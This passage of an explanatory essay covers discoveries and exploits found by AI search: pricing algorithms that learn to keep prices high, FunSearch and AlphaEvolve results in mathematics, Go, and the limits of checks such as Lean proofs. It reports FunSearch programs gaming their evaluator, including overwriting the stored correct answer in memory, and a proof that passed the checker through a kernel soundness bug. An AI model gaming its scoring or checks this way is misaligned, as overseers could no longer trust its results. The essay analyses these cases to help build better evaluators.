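In these cases, the people who objected were mostly involved in the project or had agreed to play. Pricing software is harder to judge, because it can do exactly what its owner wanted while the owner's customers pay higher prices.

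Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated a market in which several programs repeatedly set prices for competing products. Each used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning in which the program estimates the long-run profit from each price in each situation and updates its estimates from the results. It usually chooses the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another. Although the programs could not communicate, they consistently learned to charge more than they would have under normal competition. If one cut its price, the others cut theirs too, then gradually returned to high prices. The result held with different numbers of sellers, with unequal costs or demand, and under several kinds of uncertainty.

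An invented example shows why this keeps prices up. Suppose two sellers each earn 6 a day at the high price, and one can earn 9 for a day by undercutting the other. If two days of low prices follow as punishment, and it earns 3 on each, its total over the three days is 15, compared with 18 if it had kept the high price. Without the punishment, it would have earned 9, then 6, then 6, or 21 in total.

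The punishment is also the best evidence that the programs had learned a strategy for keeping prices high. High prices alone could mean that they had failed to learn how to compete, but retaliating against a price cut and then returning to high prices makes undercutting unprofitable.

Researchers have welcomed similar behaviour in other experiments. Dharna and colleagues describe agents playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do best together by cooperating but each is tempted to betray the other. Agents trained independently kept betraying each other. Agents that took account of how their opponent was learning rediscovered tit-for-tat, which means cooperating at first and betraying only a player who has betrayed them. A price truce works in much the same way, but it harms customers, whereas everyone affected by the game is a player and benefits from cooperation.

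### German petrol stations

Simulations can't show whether this happens in real markets. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for it among German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. There was no record of which stations had adopted the software, so the researchers searched for sudden changes in how each station set its prices, of the kind the software would cause. Most of these changes came around the time the software spread.

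Simply comparing adopters with other stations could be misleading. A change in the local market, for example, might lead a station to adopt the software and also affect its margins. The researchers therefore used decisions by a brand's headquarters to predict adoption at its stations, since those decisions should depend less on conditions at any one station.

In the 2020 working paper, Assad and colleagues estimated that adopting the software raised margins by 9%, but only at stations with competitors nearby. In markets with two stations, margins did not change when one adopted the software, but rose by 28% when both did. If the margin were 10 cents a litre, a 28% rise would add 1.40 euros to the cost of filling a 50-litre tank. A 2021 version of the study again found higher margins only at stations with competitors.

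Weaker competition would produce this pattern. If the software had only forecast demand better, a station with no competitors should also have gained, and so should a single adopter in a two-station market. But the researchers inferred who had adopted the software and could not see how it worked, so the study can't show that the software punished price cuts as Calvano's programs did. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, discuss another possibility, that competitors coordinate through a shared software supplier. The researchers knew of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by the software companies or the petrol brands.

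### Trading programs and the word "collusion"

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, found a similar effect in simulated financial markets. Yang (2025), who discussed the paper at a workshop, describes the setting as a repeated and extended version of the economist Albert Kyle's 1985 trading model. A few traders have information about an asset's value. If they trade heavily on it, the price soon reflects what they know and their profits shrink, so they earn more as a group if they all hold back. Q-learning programs in the role of these traders earned more than they would have under competition.

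Dou and colleagues identify two ways this can happen. In the first, the programs use a price trigger. When market prices suggest that someone has traded too heavily, they trade aggressively themselves, which wipes out the gain from doing so. This happens when there is little random trading to obscure what caused a price change, and when many investors trade without considering information about the asset's value.

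The second, which they call over-pruning bias, occurs under different conditions and requires no punishment. A program may try an aggressive trade, lose money through bad luck, and lower its estimate of the trade's value so far that it stops making such trades. It then never gets the results that would show they were profitable on average. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online magazine, says the programs share "homogenized learning biases", so they all come to trade cautiously.

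People disagree about whether any of this is collusion. Aaron Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, complains that the trading paper uses variants of the word 322 times in 44 pages, although according to its abstract the programs acted without "agreement, communication, or intent". He argues that collusion means a secret agreement, and that there can be no wrongdoing without intent.

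Brown is right about the everyday meaning of the word, and the objection is strongest for over-pruning, where the programs may not be reacting to one another. It is weaker for price triggers and for Calvano's sellers, whose punishments serve the same purpose as threats in a human cartel. The distinction matters when deciding whether anyone has broken the law, and the trading paper says that the programs can do this without the explicit coordination that antitrust rules forbid. Customers would pay the extra 1.40 euros either way, so the distinction matters much less to them.

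The pricing software would pass three of the four tests. Its owner would probably endorse it, since profit was the intended goal, not a proxy. Profits would look as good in the company's accounts as in the program's own score. The German results suggest that it works in real markets. Only the fourth test, which considers people who had no say in the design, gives a reason to object.

So by the usual definition, the software hasn't found an exploit unless its owner also meant it to compete fairly. That definition doesn't determine whether everyone else should accept the result, and designers are not well placed to decide that alone.

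### Whether fewer exploits must mean fewer discoveries

Even designers who can recognise an exploit may worry about what they will lose by preventing it. Dharna and colleagues want systems that can "transcend our expectations without escaping our intentions", and there is an argument that nobody can have both:

1. The same search process produces discoveries and exploits.
2. The process responds only to scores, so it has no way to prefer a discovery to an exploit with the same score.
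3. Anything that makes the process worse at finding exploits will therefore make it worse at finding discoveries.

FunSearch is good evidence for the first premise. It led to the largest improvement in 20 years to a lower bound in the cap set problem, the grid puzzle described earlier. Alex Novikov, one of its developers, told Dharna and colleagues that it also produced programs that altered their own inputs, or returned complex numbers to scoring code that expected ordinary ones. In one case, it found where the correct answer was stored in the computer's memory and changed it to something easier to match.

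The second premise is also sound, but the conclusion doesn't follow. The conclusion is plausible for changes that weaken the search, such as running fewer trials or keeping candidates close to known solutions. But a change to the evaluator can lower the score of an exploit without affecting the score of a discovery. A program that returns a valid set of points keeps its score if the evaluator starts rejecting complex numbers. On the tokamak, the rule about the coils excluded one control strategy, and training found another. GenProg and Karl Sims's creature simulations also produced good results after their designers closed the loopholes.

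Restricting a search can improve its results. The FunSearch team noticed a symmetry in some of its best programs and limited the search to sets with that symmetry. This made the search space much smaller, and FunSearch soon found much larger sets, which led to the record improvement.

Designers can also remove the reason for an exploit instead of forbidding it. Chu and colleagues suggest adding a channel to CycleGAN's maps, alongside the three for colour, to hold the information the second network needs to rebuild the photograph. The first network would then have less need to hide that information in the visible map.

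This reply works only if designers can find a rule that separates the exploit from the solutions they want. *Focus on Content not Noise* (2023) describes an attempt to improve CycleGAN's artificial microscope images of cell nuclei by filtering out their finest detail, which contains the hidden signal. The filter also removes some real features, including small spots inside the nuclei. The researchers argue that they don't need these features for their task, which is to recover the outlines of the nuclei. But for a biologist studying the spots, the filter would remove the most important part of the image.

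Rules based on what experts find unnatural will probably prevent more discoveries than other rules would. Before 2017, most poker players would have thought a ban on bets larger than twice the pot was sensible, but it would have prevented Libratus from finding overbets.

Telling a discovery from an exploit is also difficult in open-ended research, where no one can say in advance what success will look like. Dharna and colleagues cite *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, a 2015 book by Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, which argues that the steps towards an ambitious goal rarely look like progress towards it. An experiment by Richard Lenski's team offers some support. The researchers let small self-copying programs evolve and watched for the ability to check whether two 32-bit numbers are equal, which is a complex function. It appeared in about half the populations. In several of these, the path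 to it included harmful mutations, two of which cut the program's fitness by half but set up a later mutation that completed the function.

A filter that removed every program with a sharp drop in fitness would have blocked those paths. This is a reason to be careful with strict filters during a search, but it doesn't apply to checks on the final result. Designers can also reject an exploit as a solution and still study it. The physicists at the tokamak learned something new about their plasma from the controller before they banned it from straining the coils.

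## What unexpected solutions have contributed

Some unexpected solutions have been useful in themselves, unlike the controller that strained the tokamak. Professional Go players have adopted moves that programs found, mathematicians have set new records, and a NASA mission flew an antenna designed by an evolutionary algorithm. How much people gained has depended on whether they could check the solution and what they could learn from it.

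### Why Move 37 broke convention

AlphaGo's Move 37 was a shoulder hit on the fifth line from the edge of the Go board, against a stone on the fourth. A shoulder hit on the fourth line, against a stone on the third, lets the opponent take the two lines of territory nearest the edge in return for influence over the centre. Playing one line higher lets the opponent take three. Along ten points of the side, that could give the opponent 30 points of territory instead of 20, which players had long considered too much to concede. In an interview that Dharna and colleagues quote, David Silver says the stone became part of a pattern in the middle of the board that won AlphaGo the game.

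One famous move doesn't show that people learned from it. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) looks for signs of learning in more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. In each position, a superhuman program called KataGo chose its best move, then estimated the chance of winning after that move and after the human's. The human's move scores 100 minus the difference in percentage points. If KataGo estimates a 52% chance of winning after its own move and 49% after the human's, the human's move scores 97.

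By this measure, professional play improved very little between 1950 and 2016. It improved sharply after AlphaGo's victory in March 2016 and the arrival of other superhuman programs in 2017.

The researchers also measured novelty. In each game, they found the first move that produced a sequence no earlier game in their records had contained, and subtracted that move's number from 60. A game that leaves known play at move 10 scores 50, and earlier departures score higher. The score jumped after superhuman programs arrived, even though it should drift downwards as the records grow and games take longer to become new.

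Novel moves also improved, by about 1.11 percentage points compared with about 0.60 for familiar moves, after allowing for the player and the stage of the game. Novel moves had been 0.61 points worse than familiar ones on average, and this gap shrank to 0.09 points.

Memorising the programs' moves can't explain all of the improvement in human play. Quality also rose among the roughly 60% of human moves that differed from KataGo's choice. It rose between moves 21 and 50, although 99% of games have left known sequences by move 21, and in replies to opponents who had just departed from the program's best line.

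The study is a before-and-after comparison, with no group of professionals who lacked access to the programs. Shin and colleagues leave open whether novelty caused the improvement. KataGo also belongs to the same family as the programs players now train with, so the score can't fully separate playing better from playing more like KataGo. Since KataGo is far stronger than any person, the two probably overlap a lot.

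### New moves, fewer patterns

Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *The dual edges of AI*, found a drawback in professional Go, where play became more concentrated in a few patterns. They tracked corner patterns, defined as the first eight alternating moves in one corner, through nearly 70,000 professional games from 2003 to 2021. The pattern that became most popular had almost never appeared before February 2017, when a superhuman program first became publicly available. It soon made up 18.7% of all patterns played. The combined share of the four most common patterns stayed between 8% and 13% for about 15 years, then rose to 37%.

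The strongest players converged the most. In 2021, ten patterns made up 66.8% of those played by the top tenth of professionals, compared with 52.6% for the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues suggest this is because the programs recommend moves without explaining them, so a player needs great skill to work out why a move is good and how to follow it up. *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) describes a similar narrowing on an online chess platform, where openings became less varied as players gained more experience with AI analysis.

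Games can become more novel while corner patterns become less varied. Shin's measure compares the sequence of moves over the whole board with past games, whereas Choi's compares play in single corners. A few new corner patterns can still combine into games nobody has played before.

Two longer histories suggest that AlphaGo was not the only cause of change. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, examined the first two moves of 118,348 games played since 1600. The mix of openings changed unusually fast in 2018, but the yearly rate of change soon fell back to its earlier level. Players may still have kept the new openings, since only the rate of change fell. Two moves also give a limited view of play, since only eight openings cover 90% of the games.

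In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly the fate of each part of the board depends on the others. They found that professionals have come to leave more areas unresolved at once. The rise began around 2008, when the generation of programs before AlphaGo was improving, and peaked between 2016 and 2019. By this measure, AlphaGo sped up a change that was already under way.

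### How FunSearch builds a cap set

The evidence from mathematics is cleaner, because anyone can check a new record. The cap set problem is to find the largest set of grid points with no three in a line. Each coordinate is 0, 1 or 2, and three points are in a line if, in every coordinate, their values are all the same or all different. In two dimensions, the largest cap set has four of the nine points. Mathematicians know the exact maximum size only up to six dimensions.

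Romera-Paredes and colleagues applied FunSearch to the problem as follows:

1. The researchers wrote a fixed program that starts with an empty set and takes the grid's points in order of priority. It adds each point unless that would complete a line. Every set it builds is therefore valid.
2. The language model wrote only the function that gives each point its priority. The initial version gave every point the same priority.
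3. The evaluator counted the points in the finished set, and this number was the score.
4. FunSearch ran its usual loop on ten separate populations of functions. Every four hours, it discarded the five whose best functions scored lowest and restarted each one from a good function in a surviving population.

With the initial function, if the program takes tied points in counting order, it selects exactly the points whose coordinates are all 0 or 1. In eight dimensions, that gives a set of 2^8, or 256, points. The largest set known before FunSearch had 496, and FunSearch found one with 512.

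The researchers had a short program as well as a list of 512 points, and they used the program to understand the list. It produced the points in order of priority, and the first 128 were half of all the points without zeros. The code compared coordinates in mirrored positions, such as the second and the last. By counting how many of these pairs matched, the researchers found that this half consisted of exactly the zero-free points with at least two matching pairs. They worked out similar rules for the rest and wrote down a complete construction, which resembles a famous cap set in six dimensions.

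### The symmetry in the code

Mathematicians also want to know how fast cap sets can grow as dimensions are added. They measure this growth by the capacity C, which is the smallest number that c_n^(1/n) never exceeds, where c_n is the size of the largest cap set in n dimensions. The 512-point set implies that C is at least 512^(1/8), or about 2.181, which is weaker than the lower bound of 2.2180 that mathematicians had already proved.

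To improve that bound, the FunSearch team looked for admissible sets, which can be used to combine small cap sets into large ones. An admissible set is a collection of vectors whose entries are 0, 1 or 2. Every vector has the same number of nonzero entries, but no two have them in exactly the same positions. Any three vectors must also have a position where their entries are 0, 1 and 2, or two 0s and a 1, or two 0s and a 2. As before, FunSearch used a priority function to decide which vectors to add. It found a full-size set of 792 vectors with 12 entries each, seven of them nonzero, which raised the bound to 2.2184.

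The researchers then read the priority function. It went through the 12 positions but used only the remainder of each position's number divided by four, and it compared entries only if their positions were a multiple of four apart. The positions therefore fell into four groups of three: 0, 4 and 8; 1, 5 and 9; 2, 6 and 10; and 3, 7 and 11. Rotating the entries within a group left a vector's priority unchanged.

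The researchers confirmed that the set itself had the same symmetry. They needed to check because the fixed program might have rejected some high-priority vectors and accepted their rotated versions. They had also made the code easier to read by running FunSearch again with a small bonus for functions that gave high priority to fewer vectors the program had to reject.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues estimate that fewer than 1% of full-size sets of this kind are symmetric. Yet all three runs that found a full-size set found a symmetric one. The researchers guessed that larger symmetric sets existed too, so they searched only for those, which made the search small enough to handle longer vectors.

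| Source of the bound | Lower bound on C |
|---|---|
| Previous record | 2.2180 |
| FunSearch, 12 entries | 2.2184 |
| Symmetric search, 15 entries | 2.2195 |
| Symmetric search, 24 entries | 2.2202 |

About four fifths of the total improvement came after people had read the code. The remaining gap to the best upper bound, 2.756, is much larger than the total improvement.

A second application, online bin packing, is more practical. Items arrive one at a time, and a program has to put each into a bin without knowing what will come next. A standard rule chooses the fullest bin that still has room. This can leave gaps that no item can fill, such as a gap of 18 when the smallest item is 20. FunSearch's rules mostly use the fullest bin only when the fit is very tight, and otherwise leave more room. In a test with 100,000 items, the standard rule used 3.79% more bins than a theoretical minimum,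 and FunSearch's used 0.03% more. FunSearch had trained on sets of only 5,000 items, so its rule also worked on larger sets.

### AlphaEvolve's results

Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025 and reported its results on more than 50 open problems. The system matched the best known result on about 75% of them, improved on it in about 20%, and fell short in the remaining 5% or so.

In November 2025, Georgiev and colleagues reported on AlphaEvolve's results on 67 problems in analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. It matched the best known results on most of them, improved on several and fell short on others. The researchers say experts could probably have achieved some of the improvements with traditional methods. They see scale as the main advantage, since preparing a problem usually took no more than a few hours. On one simple problem, the cheapest way to beat the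 published record was to run AlphaEvolve many times with a cheap language model, which cost a few dollars in total.

In its usual mode, AlphaEvolve is less readable than FunSearch because its search programs are often hard to interpret, although people can still study the objects they find. In another mode, it has to write one program that solves a problem at every size, which is harder but can produce a general solution. For the finite field Kakeya problem, where the goal is to find the smallest set that contains a line in every direction, AlphaEvolve proposed a general construction. Another AI system, Deep Think, proved that it worked and found a formula for its size, and a third, AlphaProof, turned the proof into a form that a computer could check. Other AlphaEvolve constructions led Terence Tao, one of the researchers, to write two further papers.

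In March 2026, Bérczi reported trying AlphaEvolve on three well-known conjectures in combinatorics. One is that people can always reconstruct a network of three or more points from a set of copies that each lack a different point. The experiments led to new conjectures and explicit algorithms, but no proofs.

AI can now do more in mathematics than these searches showed. Dharna and colleagues note that AI systems have since solved some important open problems on their own. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve are still useful examples because their researchers published so much about how they got their results.

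### Ten dimensions from two crystals

Mario Krenn's program designed quantum optics experiments from simulated laboratory parts, such as lasers, beam splitters and crystals that emit pairs of photons. It combined parts at random and calculated the quantum state they would produce. When an arrangement created a useful kind of entanglement, the program added it to its stock of parts for use in later designs.

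Krenn explained the result to Dharna and colleagues by comparing a photon's state to a colour. In a two-dimensional entangled pair, the two photons can be both red and both green at once, and a third dimension adds the possibility that both are blue. In March 2014, Krenn gave the program two crystals and enough resources for two three-dimensional pairs. Combining them gives 3 × 3 joint states, so Krenn put the limit at nine dimensions. The program exceeded that limit within a week.

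Krenn had assumed that each crystal would produce one pair. In the program's design, either the first crystal produced all the photons or the second one did, and under quantum mechanics both possibilities remained open. The program also lined up the photons' paths so that the photons could not be traced to either crystal. This made their origin an extra property that could be entangled.

After several days of discussion with Anton Zeilinger, his doctoral supervisor, Krenn recognised the technique as one from the early 1990s that nobody had linked to this kind of entanglement. The team worked out many other cases by hand and published the general idea in 2017. Krenn says that none of them invented the idea, because they were analysing what the computer had shown them.

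Following up a pattern in the numbers also revealed a connection to graph theory. There were 1, 1, 6 and 6,240 ways to combine one, two, three and four photon-pair sources, respectively. An online encyclopedia of number sequences listed the same numbers as the count of ways to divide all the links between an even number of points into sets, where each set pairs every point with exactly one other. Four points, for example, have six links, which divide into three such sets in only one way.

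Krenn's team could now draw an experiment as a network, turn a question about photons into one about networks, and translate the answer back. The theory that people built from the 10-dimensional state has since led to many more results. Researchers have used it to predict new kinds of interference between photons, and several groups have observed some of them.

### New detectors and an evolved antenna

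Krenn later worked with Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari on gravitational-wave detectors, which use lasers to measure tiny distortions of space. In 2025, they published computer-generated designs with unusual layouts that outperformed the best human designs in simulation, under realistic limits on the equipment. These designs could increase the volume of the universe that a detector can observe by up to 50 times. That figure depends on the simulation, however, and the tokamak case showed that a simulation can omit limits that matter to the people who run the machine. The researchers also studied the best designs to learn which physical ideas made them work.

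NASA's evolved antenna worked in real use, which is a harder test. Its Space Technology 5 mission needed small antennas that could send circularly polarised waves over a wide beam. The electric field of such a wave rotates as it travels, which makes the link less sensitive to the spacecraft's orientation. The antennas also had to work at separate frequencies for sending and receiving, and these requirements conflicted.

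The algorithm started with simple antenna shapes, added or changed pieces partly at random, and calculated how well each design met the requirements. It arrived at an odd, asymmetrical shape. Each satellite carried one evolved antenna and one with a more standard design. The satellites launched on 22 March 2006 and operated for the planned mission. The evolved antenna was the first artificially evolved object to fly in space. NASA later used evolved antennas on a spacecraft that studied the Moon's atmosphere.

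### What the successes share

A fast and reliable evaluator made all of these results possible. Counting a cap set takes a fraction of a second, and the rules of Go determine who has won. The physics of antennas and simple optical experiments is understood well enough for a computer to test many designs. For FunSearch, Romera-Paredes and colleagues add that the score should show degrees of progress and that people should be able to isolate the part of the program that needs to evolve.

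A readable form was less essential. Engineers could measure the antenna and fly it without a theory of why its shape worked. But people could do much more with a solution they could read. The code behind the admissible set led to a much better bound, and the optical design led to a theory. In Go, where the programs gave no reasons, the strongest players followed the programs' new patterns most closely.

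Without a reliable evaluator, a search may produce little more than a promising guess. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (Bérczi, 2026) describes a search of this kind. The problem concerns shapes defined by equations, which can have sharp points or cross themselves. Mathematicians smooth out these places by repeating an operation called blowing up, and they need to show that the process always ends.

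One way to prove that the smoothing process ends is to find a ranking function, which gives each stage a value that keeps falling and can't fall forever. Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964 that the smoothing is always possible when working with ordinary numbers, and later mathematicians found ranking functions for it. In number systems where counting wraps round at a prime (with 3, it goes 0, 1, 2, 0, 1, 2), nobody has found a general ranking function, and the problem is unsolved in four or more dimensions.

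Bérczi used AlphaEvolve to look for a function that worked on 71 difficult examples. The function could stall or rise for a limited time, as long as it eventually fell. AlphaEvolve found one that followed this rule on all 71, and Bérczi based a conjecture on it, but he then found a counterexample.

Bérczi expanded the set to 100 examples, including the counterexamples, and AlphaEvolve found another function with a perfect score. This function supports a new conjecture, but 100 examples can't prove a claim about infinitely many shapes. Although the evaluator was fast, the function was readable, and an expert studied it closely, a perfect score did not settle the question as the count of a cap set does. Bérczi's careful reading was still valuable because it showed that the first conjecture was false.

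### Whether failed runs change the picture

Researchers tend to publish the searches that worked, so a list of successes could make these methods look more dependable than they are. FunSearch is an unusually good case for checking this because Romera-Paredes and colleagues reported how often their runs succeeded.

| Goal | Runs | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions | 140 | 4 |
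| Full admissible set, 12 entries | 5 | 3 |
| Full symmetric admissible set, 15 entries | 5 | 2 |
| Packing rule better than two standard ones | 10 | 10 |

On average, one run in 35 found the 512-point set. At that rate, five runs would have had about an 87% chance of missing it. The researchers estimated that one admissible-set experiment would cost between $800 and $1,400. If the cap set runs cost about the same, each success cost roughly $28,000 to $49,000.

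The 512-point set is valid however many runs it took to find, and anyone can check it. The 136 unsuccessful runs affect the expected cost of the next discovery, and whether someone with less money should try the method.

The number of attempts alone does not explain FunSearch's success. When the researchers replaced the language model with random changes to the code, the search tried 50 million programs and still fell at least 240 vectors short of the 15-entry set's full size of 3,003. A leading conventional solver, running 1,024 versions of the problem in parallel for at least 50 hours each, failed to find the full 12-entry set that FunSearch found in three runs out of five.

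The objection is stronger against the single cases. Nobody has published how many optical searches found nothing useful for each one like Krenn's, or how many evolved antennas engineers abandoned, so there is no success rate for these cases, just as there was none for the collections of anecdotes discussed earlier. This problem affects the Go studies less because they used large archives of professional games instead of picking out players who had improved.

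Even if every failed run were recorded, the results would still be selective, because people choose which problems to try. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve did best when a problem had a smooth score that it could improve in small steps, and sometimes struggled otherwise. Their results are therefore a poor guide to how often such a search would succeed when nobody can write a good score for the problem.

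## Checking a solution without understanding it

Mathematicians could accept FunSearch's 512-point cap set without trusting FunSearch or knowing how its program had chosen the points. A cap set is a set of grid points with no three on a line, and in this grid the line through any two points contains exactly one other point. A computer can therefore check the set by going through all 130,816 pairs and confirming that the third point on each line is not in the set. This takes a fraction of a second, even though finding a set this large is hard enough that most of FunSearch's runs failed to do it.

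A list of points like this is a certificate, an object that people can check without knowing where it came from. Certificates are easiest to get for claims that something exists. One example proves that a cap set of 512 points exists, but proving that no larger one exists requires ruling out every set of 513 points. Georgiev and colleagues describe AlphaEvolve as a tool for finding good examples, not for proving limits that every example must obey. It can still help refute a false claim about every case by finding a single counterexample.

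### The Jacobian counterexample

In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced in a short social media post that the Jacobian conjecture was false. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* calls the conjecture a very old and well-known problem. It is about polynomial maps, which take a list of numbers and return another list of the same length, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks a small region around a point. If the determinant isn't zero at a point, the map has an inverse near that point, so two nearby inputs never give the same output. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map as a whole has an inverse.

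The counterexample takes three numbers, x, y and z, and returns three others:

u = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

v = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

w = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Checking the counterexample takes two steps. The first is to calculate the determinant, which is −2 everywhere because every term containing x, y or z cancels. The second is to put in the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), which all give (−1/4, 0, 0). For example, w is 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0 at the second point and −2 − 4.5 + 6.5 = 0 at the third. A map that sends three points to the same place can't have an inverse, so the conjecture is false in three dimensions, and therefore in all higher ones.

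Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* verifies the counterexample with a few lines of computer algebra. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) checks it in Isabelle, a program for verifying proofs. Other people published checks in Lean, a similar program, on the day of the announcement.

According to Ramos and colleagues, the announcement credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Anthropic's Claude Fable with work that led to the map. Fable is a general-purpose language model, so this is not a case of a system built to optimise one narrow objective. But the check would be the same if an evolutionary algorithm or a person had found the map.

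Even after the check, the example looks like a huge coincidence. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new, Terence Tao points out that the determinant of such a map could have had degree 18. For it to be constant, 1,329 coefficients must all be zero, but a polynomial of degree seven in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust. (The post prints 1,299, but its own formula gives 1,329.) Tao thought it very unlikely that brute force would find such a map.

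Other people had already explained the example geometrically, and Tao rewrote their explanation with as few "miracles" as possible. His version starts by multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic to get a cubic. The cubic (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3), for instance, arises in three ways, because any of its three factors can be the linear one while the other two make up the quadratic. This is why the map sends three points to the same place.

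The same picture shows why the map has an inverse near every point. Suppose the linear polynomial has the root 1 and the quadratic has the roots 2 and 3. A slight change to their product, the cubic, might move its roots to 1.01, 2.01 and 2.99, but 1.01 still clearly belongs to the linear polynomial. This works as long as the two polynomials never share a root, and a condition in the construction guarantees that they don't.

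The two polynomials have five coefficients in total, and two conditions on them leave a three-dimensional curved space. The last requirement is that polynomial formulas convert between this space and ordinary three-dimensional space in both directions. This holds for one special choice of the second condition. Tao proves it by calculation in his post but writes, "I do not have a completely satisfactory geometric explanation for this miracle."

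This digestion did not add to the disproof of the conjecture, but it gave reasons for two of the three properties that the example needs and showed exactly where the third still rests on a calculation. *Jacobian Conjecture*, by Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, instead uses a few simple properties to explain which combinations of x, y and z appear in the formulas, but these properties do not explain the coefficients.

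### What each kind of check can miss

A check establishes only that a solution has the property it tests. The table ranks six kinds of check roughly by how many ways a bad solution could pass, starting with the fewest.

| Kind of check | What a pass establishes | What can slip through |
|---|---|---|
| Computer-checked proof | The formal statement follows from the axioms | A statement that doesn't match the intended claim, or a bug in the checker |
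| Exact computation | This particular object has the property | A mistake in the evaluator's code |
| Finite tests | The solution works on the tested inputs | A failure on any other input |
| Simulation | It works in the modelled conditions | Anything the simulator omits or gets wrong |
| Physical trial | It worked in one place on one occasion | Dependence on the surroundings, or slow damage |
| Learned judge | A model gave it a good score | Anything that looks good to that model, including nonsense |

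Three of these checks failed to catch bad solutions described earlier. Bérczi's first ranking function passed finite tests, Feldt's aircraft brakes passed a simulation, and Layzell's radio-like circuits passed a physical trial.

Whether a simulation or a physical trial is the stronger check is debatable. A physical trial can't contain a programming mistake about the laws of physics, so it is usually better evidence that a device works at all. But engineers can simulate thousands of conditions for the cost of one trial, and a simulation can't damage a real tokamak. Engineers normally use both, and an antenna that works in a simulator and then in a laboratory has passed two checks with different weaknesses.

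People often conclude more from a check than it supports. Li (2026), in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, calls this "claim drift" and lists, for each kind of evidence, a claim it supports and a stronger claim it does not. When a robotic laboratory makes a target material, for example, the measurements support the claim that the material met the stated criteria, but not that it is new or ready for use. A proof checker or a set of tests can show that a proof or program satisfies the stated constraints, but not why it does.

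### Moving from tests to a proof

Researchers can sometimes start with a quick check and move to a stronger one. Georgiev and colleagues did this for the finite field Kakeya problem, the search for small sets of grid points that contain a line in every direction. Each coordinate of the grid has p possible values, where p is a prime number, and a good construction has to work for infinitely many primes. They scored AlphaEvolve's constructions by the average size of the sets, adjusted for the size of the grid, over many large primes. A construction could therefore have scored well and still failed for a prime that wasn't tested.

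When a construction did well, the researchers asked Deep Think for a formula for its size, with a proof. For one construction in three dimensions, which works for primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, the formula was

p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8.

For p = 5, this gives 53 of the grid's 125 points. The researchers compared Deep Think's formulas with the actual sizes of the sets for several primes. A match gave them some confidence in the proof, although a wrong argument can still lead to a right formula. In one case, to be certain, they used AlphaProof to translate the written proof into Lean.

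The stronger checks were unavailable in four dimensions. Deep Think's proof involved elliptic curves and was too difficult for AlphaProof, which could use only mathematics already in Lean's library. There was also no exact formula for the size of the set, so the researchers had nothing to compare their counts with. They had to check the proof by hand, and did the same in five dimensions. Formal proof has since become practical for much harder mathematics. Claude, for example, has written an enormous formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

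### The statement and the checker

Lean is a proof assistant, a program in which people or AI systems write proofs in a formal language. A core component called the kernel checks every step. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), which describes a large collaboration that used Lean, notes that a verified proof is only as trustworthy as the kernel, and that Lean does not protect against users stating the wrong theorem.

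People don't have to check the intermediate steps of a formal proof, however strange they look. *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026) responds to a critic of the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. The proof used a trivially true condition, and the critic argued that the kernel had checked only how the proof was put together, "not that the argument holds". The response is that for a formal proof, these are the same thing. A trivial step may contribute nothing, but the remaining steps still have to lead to the conclusion, and the kernel has checked that they do.

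Trust in the proof depends on whether the formal version of the Riemann hypothesis matches the one mathematicians mean, whether anyone has added an axiom or left a gap, and whether the software that checks it works correctly. Lean's kernel and independent checkers have checked an exported copy of the proof.

Misstated theorems are fairly common. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes an audit of the formal problems that researchers use to test theorem-proving systems. Automatic checks raised 4,833 warnings and found 399 proven faults. The most serious were statements that were provably false or vacuously true. A vacuous statement is true only because nothing meets its conditions, like "every even prime number greater than 2 is a perfect square". A system can prove such a statement without solving the intended problem.

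Other faults came from Lean's conventions for arithmetic. Every operation has to return an answer, so 2/0 is 0, and 2 − 3 is also 0 when only non-negative whole numbers are allowed. A statement such as "(n − 1) + 1 = n for every n" looks true but is false for these numbers, because the left side equals 1 when n is 0. Simple programs can find many of these errors, but they can't determine whether a statement captures what a mathematician meant. Language models can help with that, though people still have to confirm the results.

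Lean's kernel has failed too. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. According to the conjecture, you always reach 1 if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd. Lean and Nanoda, an independent checker, both accepted the disproof, as Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* recounts. But it was invalid because it exploited a soundness bug, a fault that lets the kernel accept a proof of something false. Any such bug is serious because a contradiction can be used to prove any statement.

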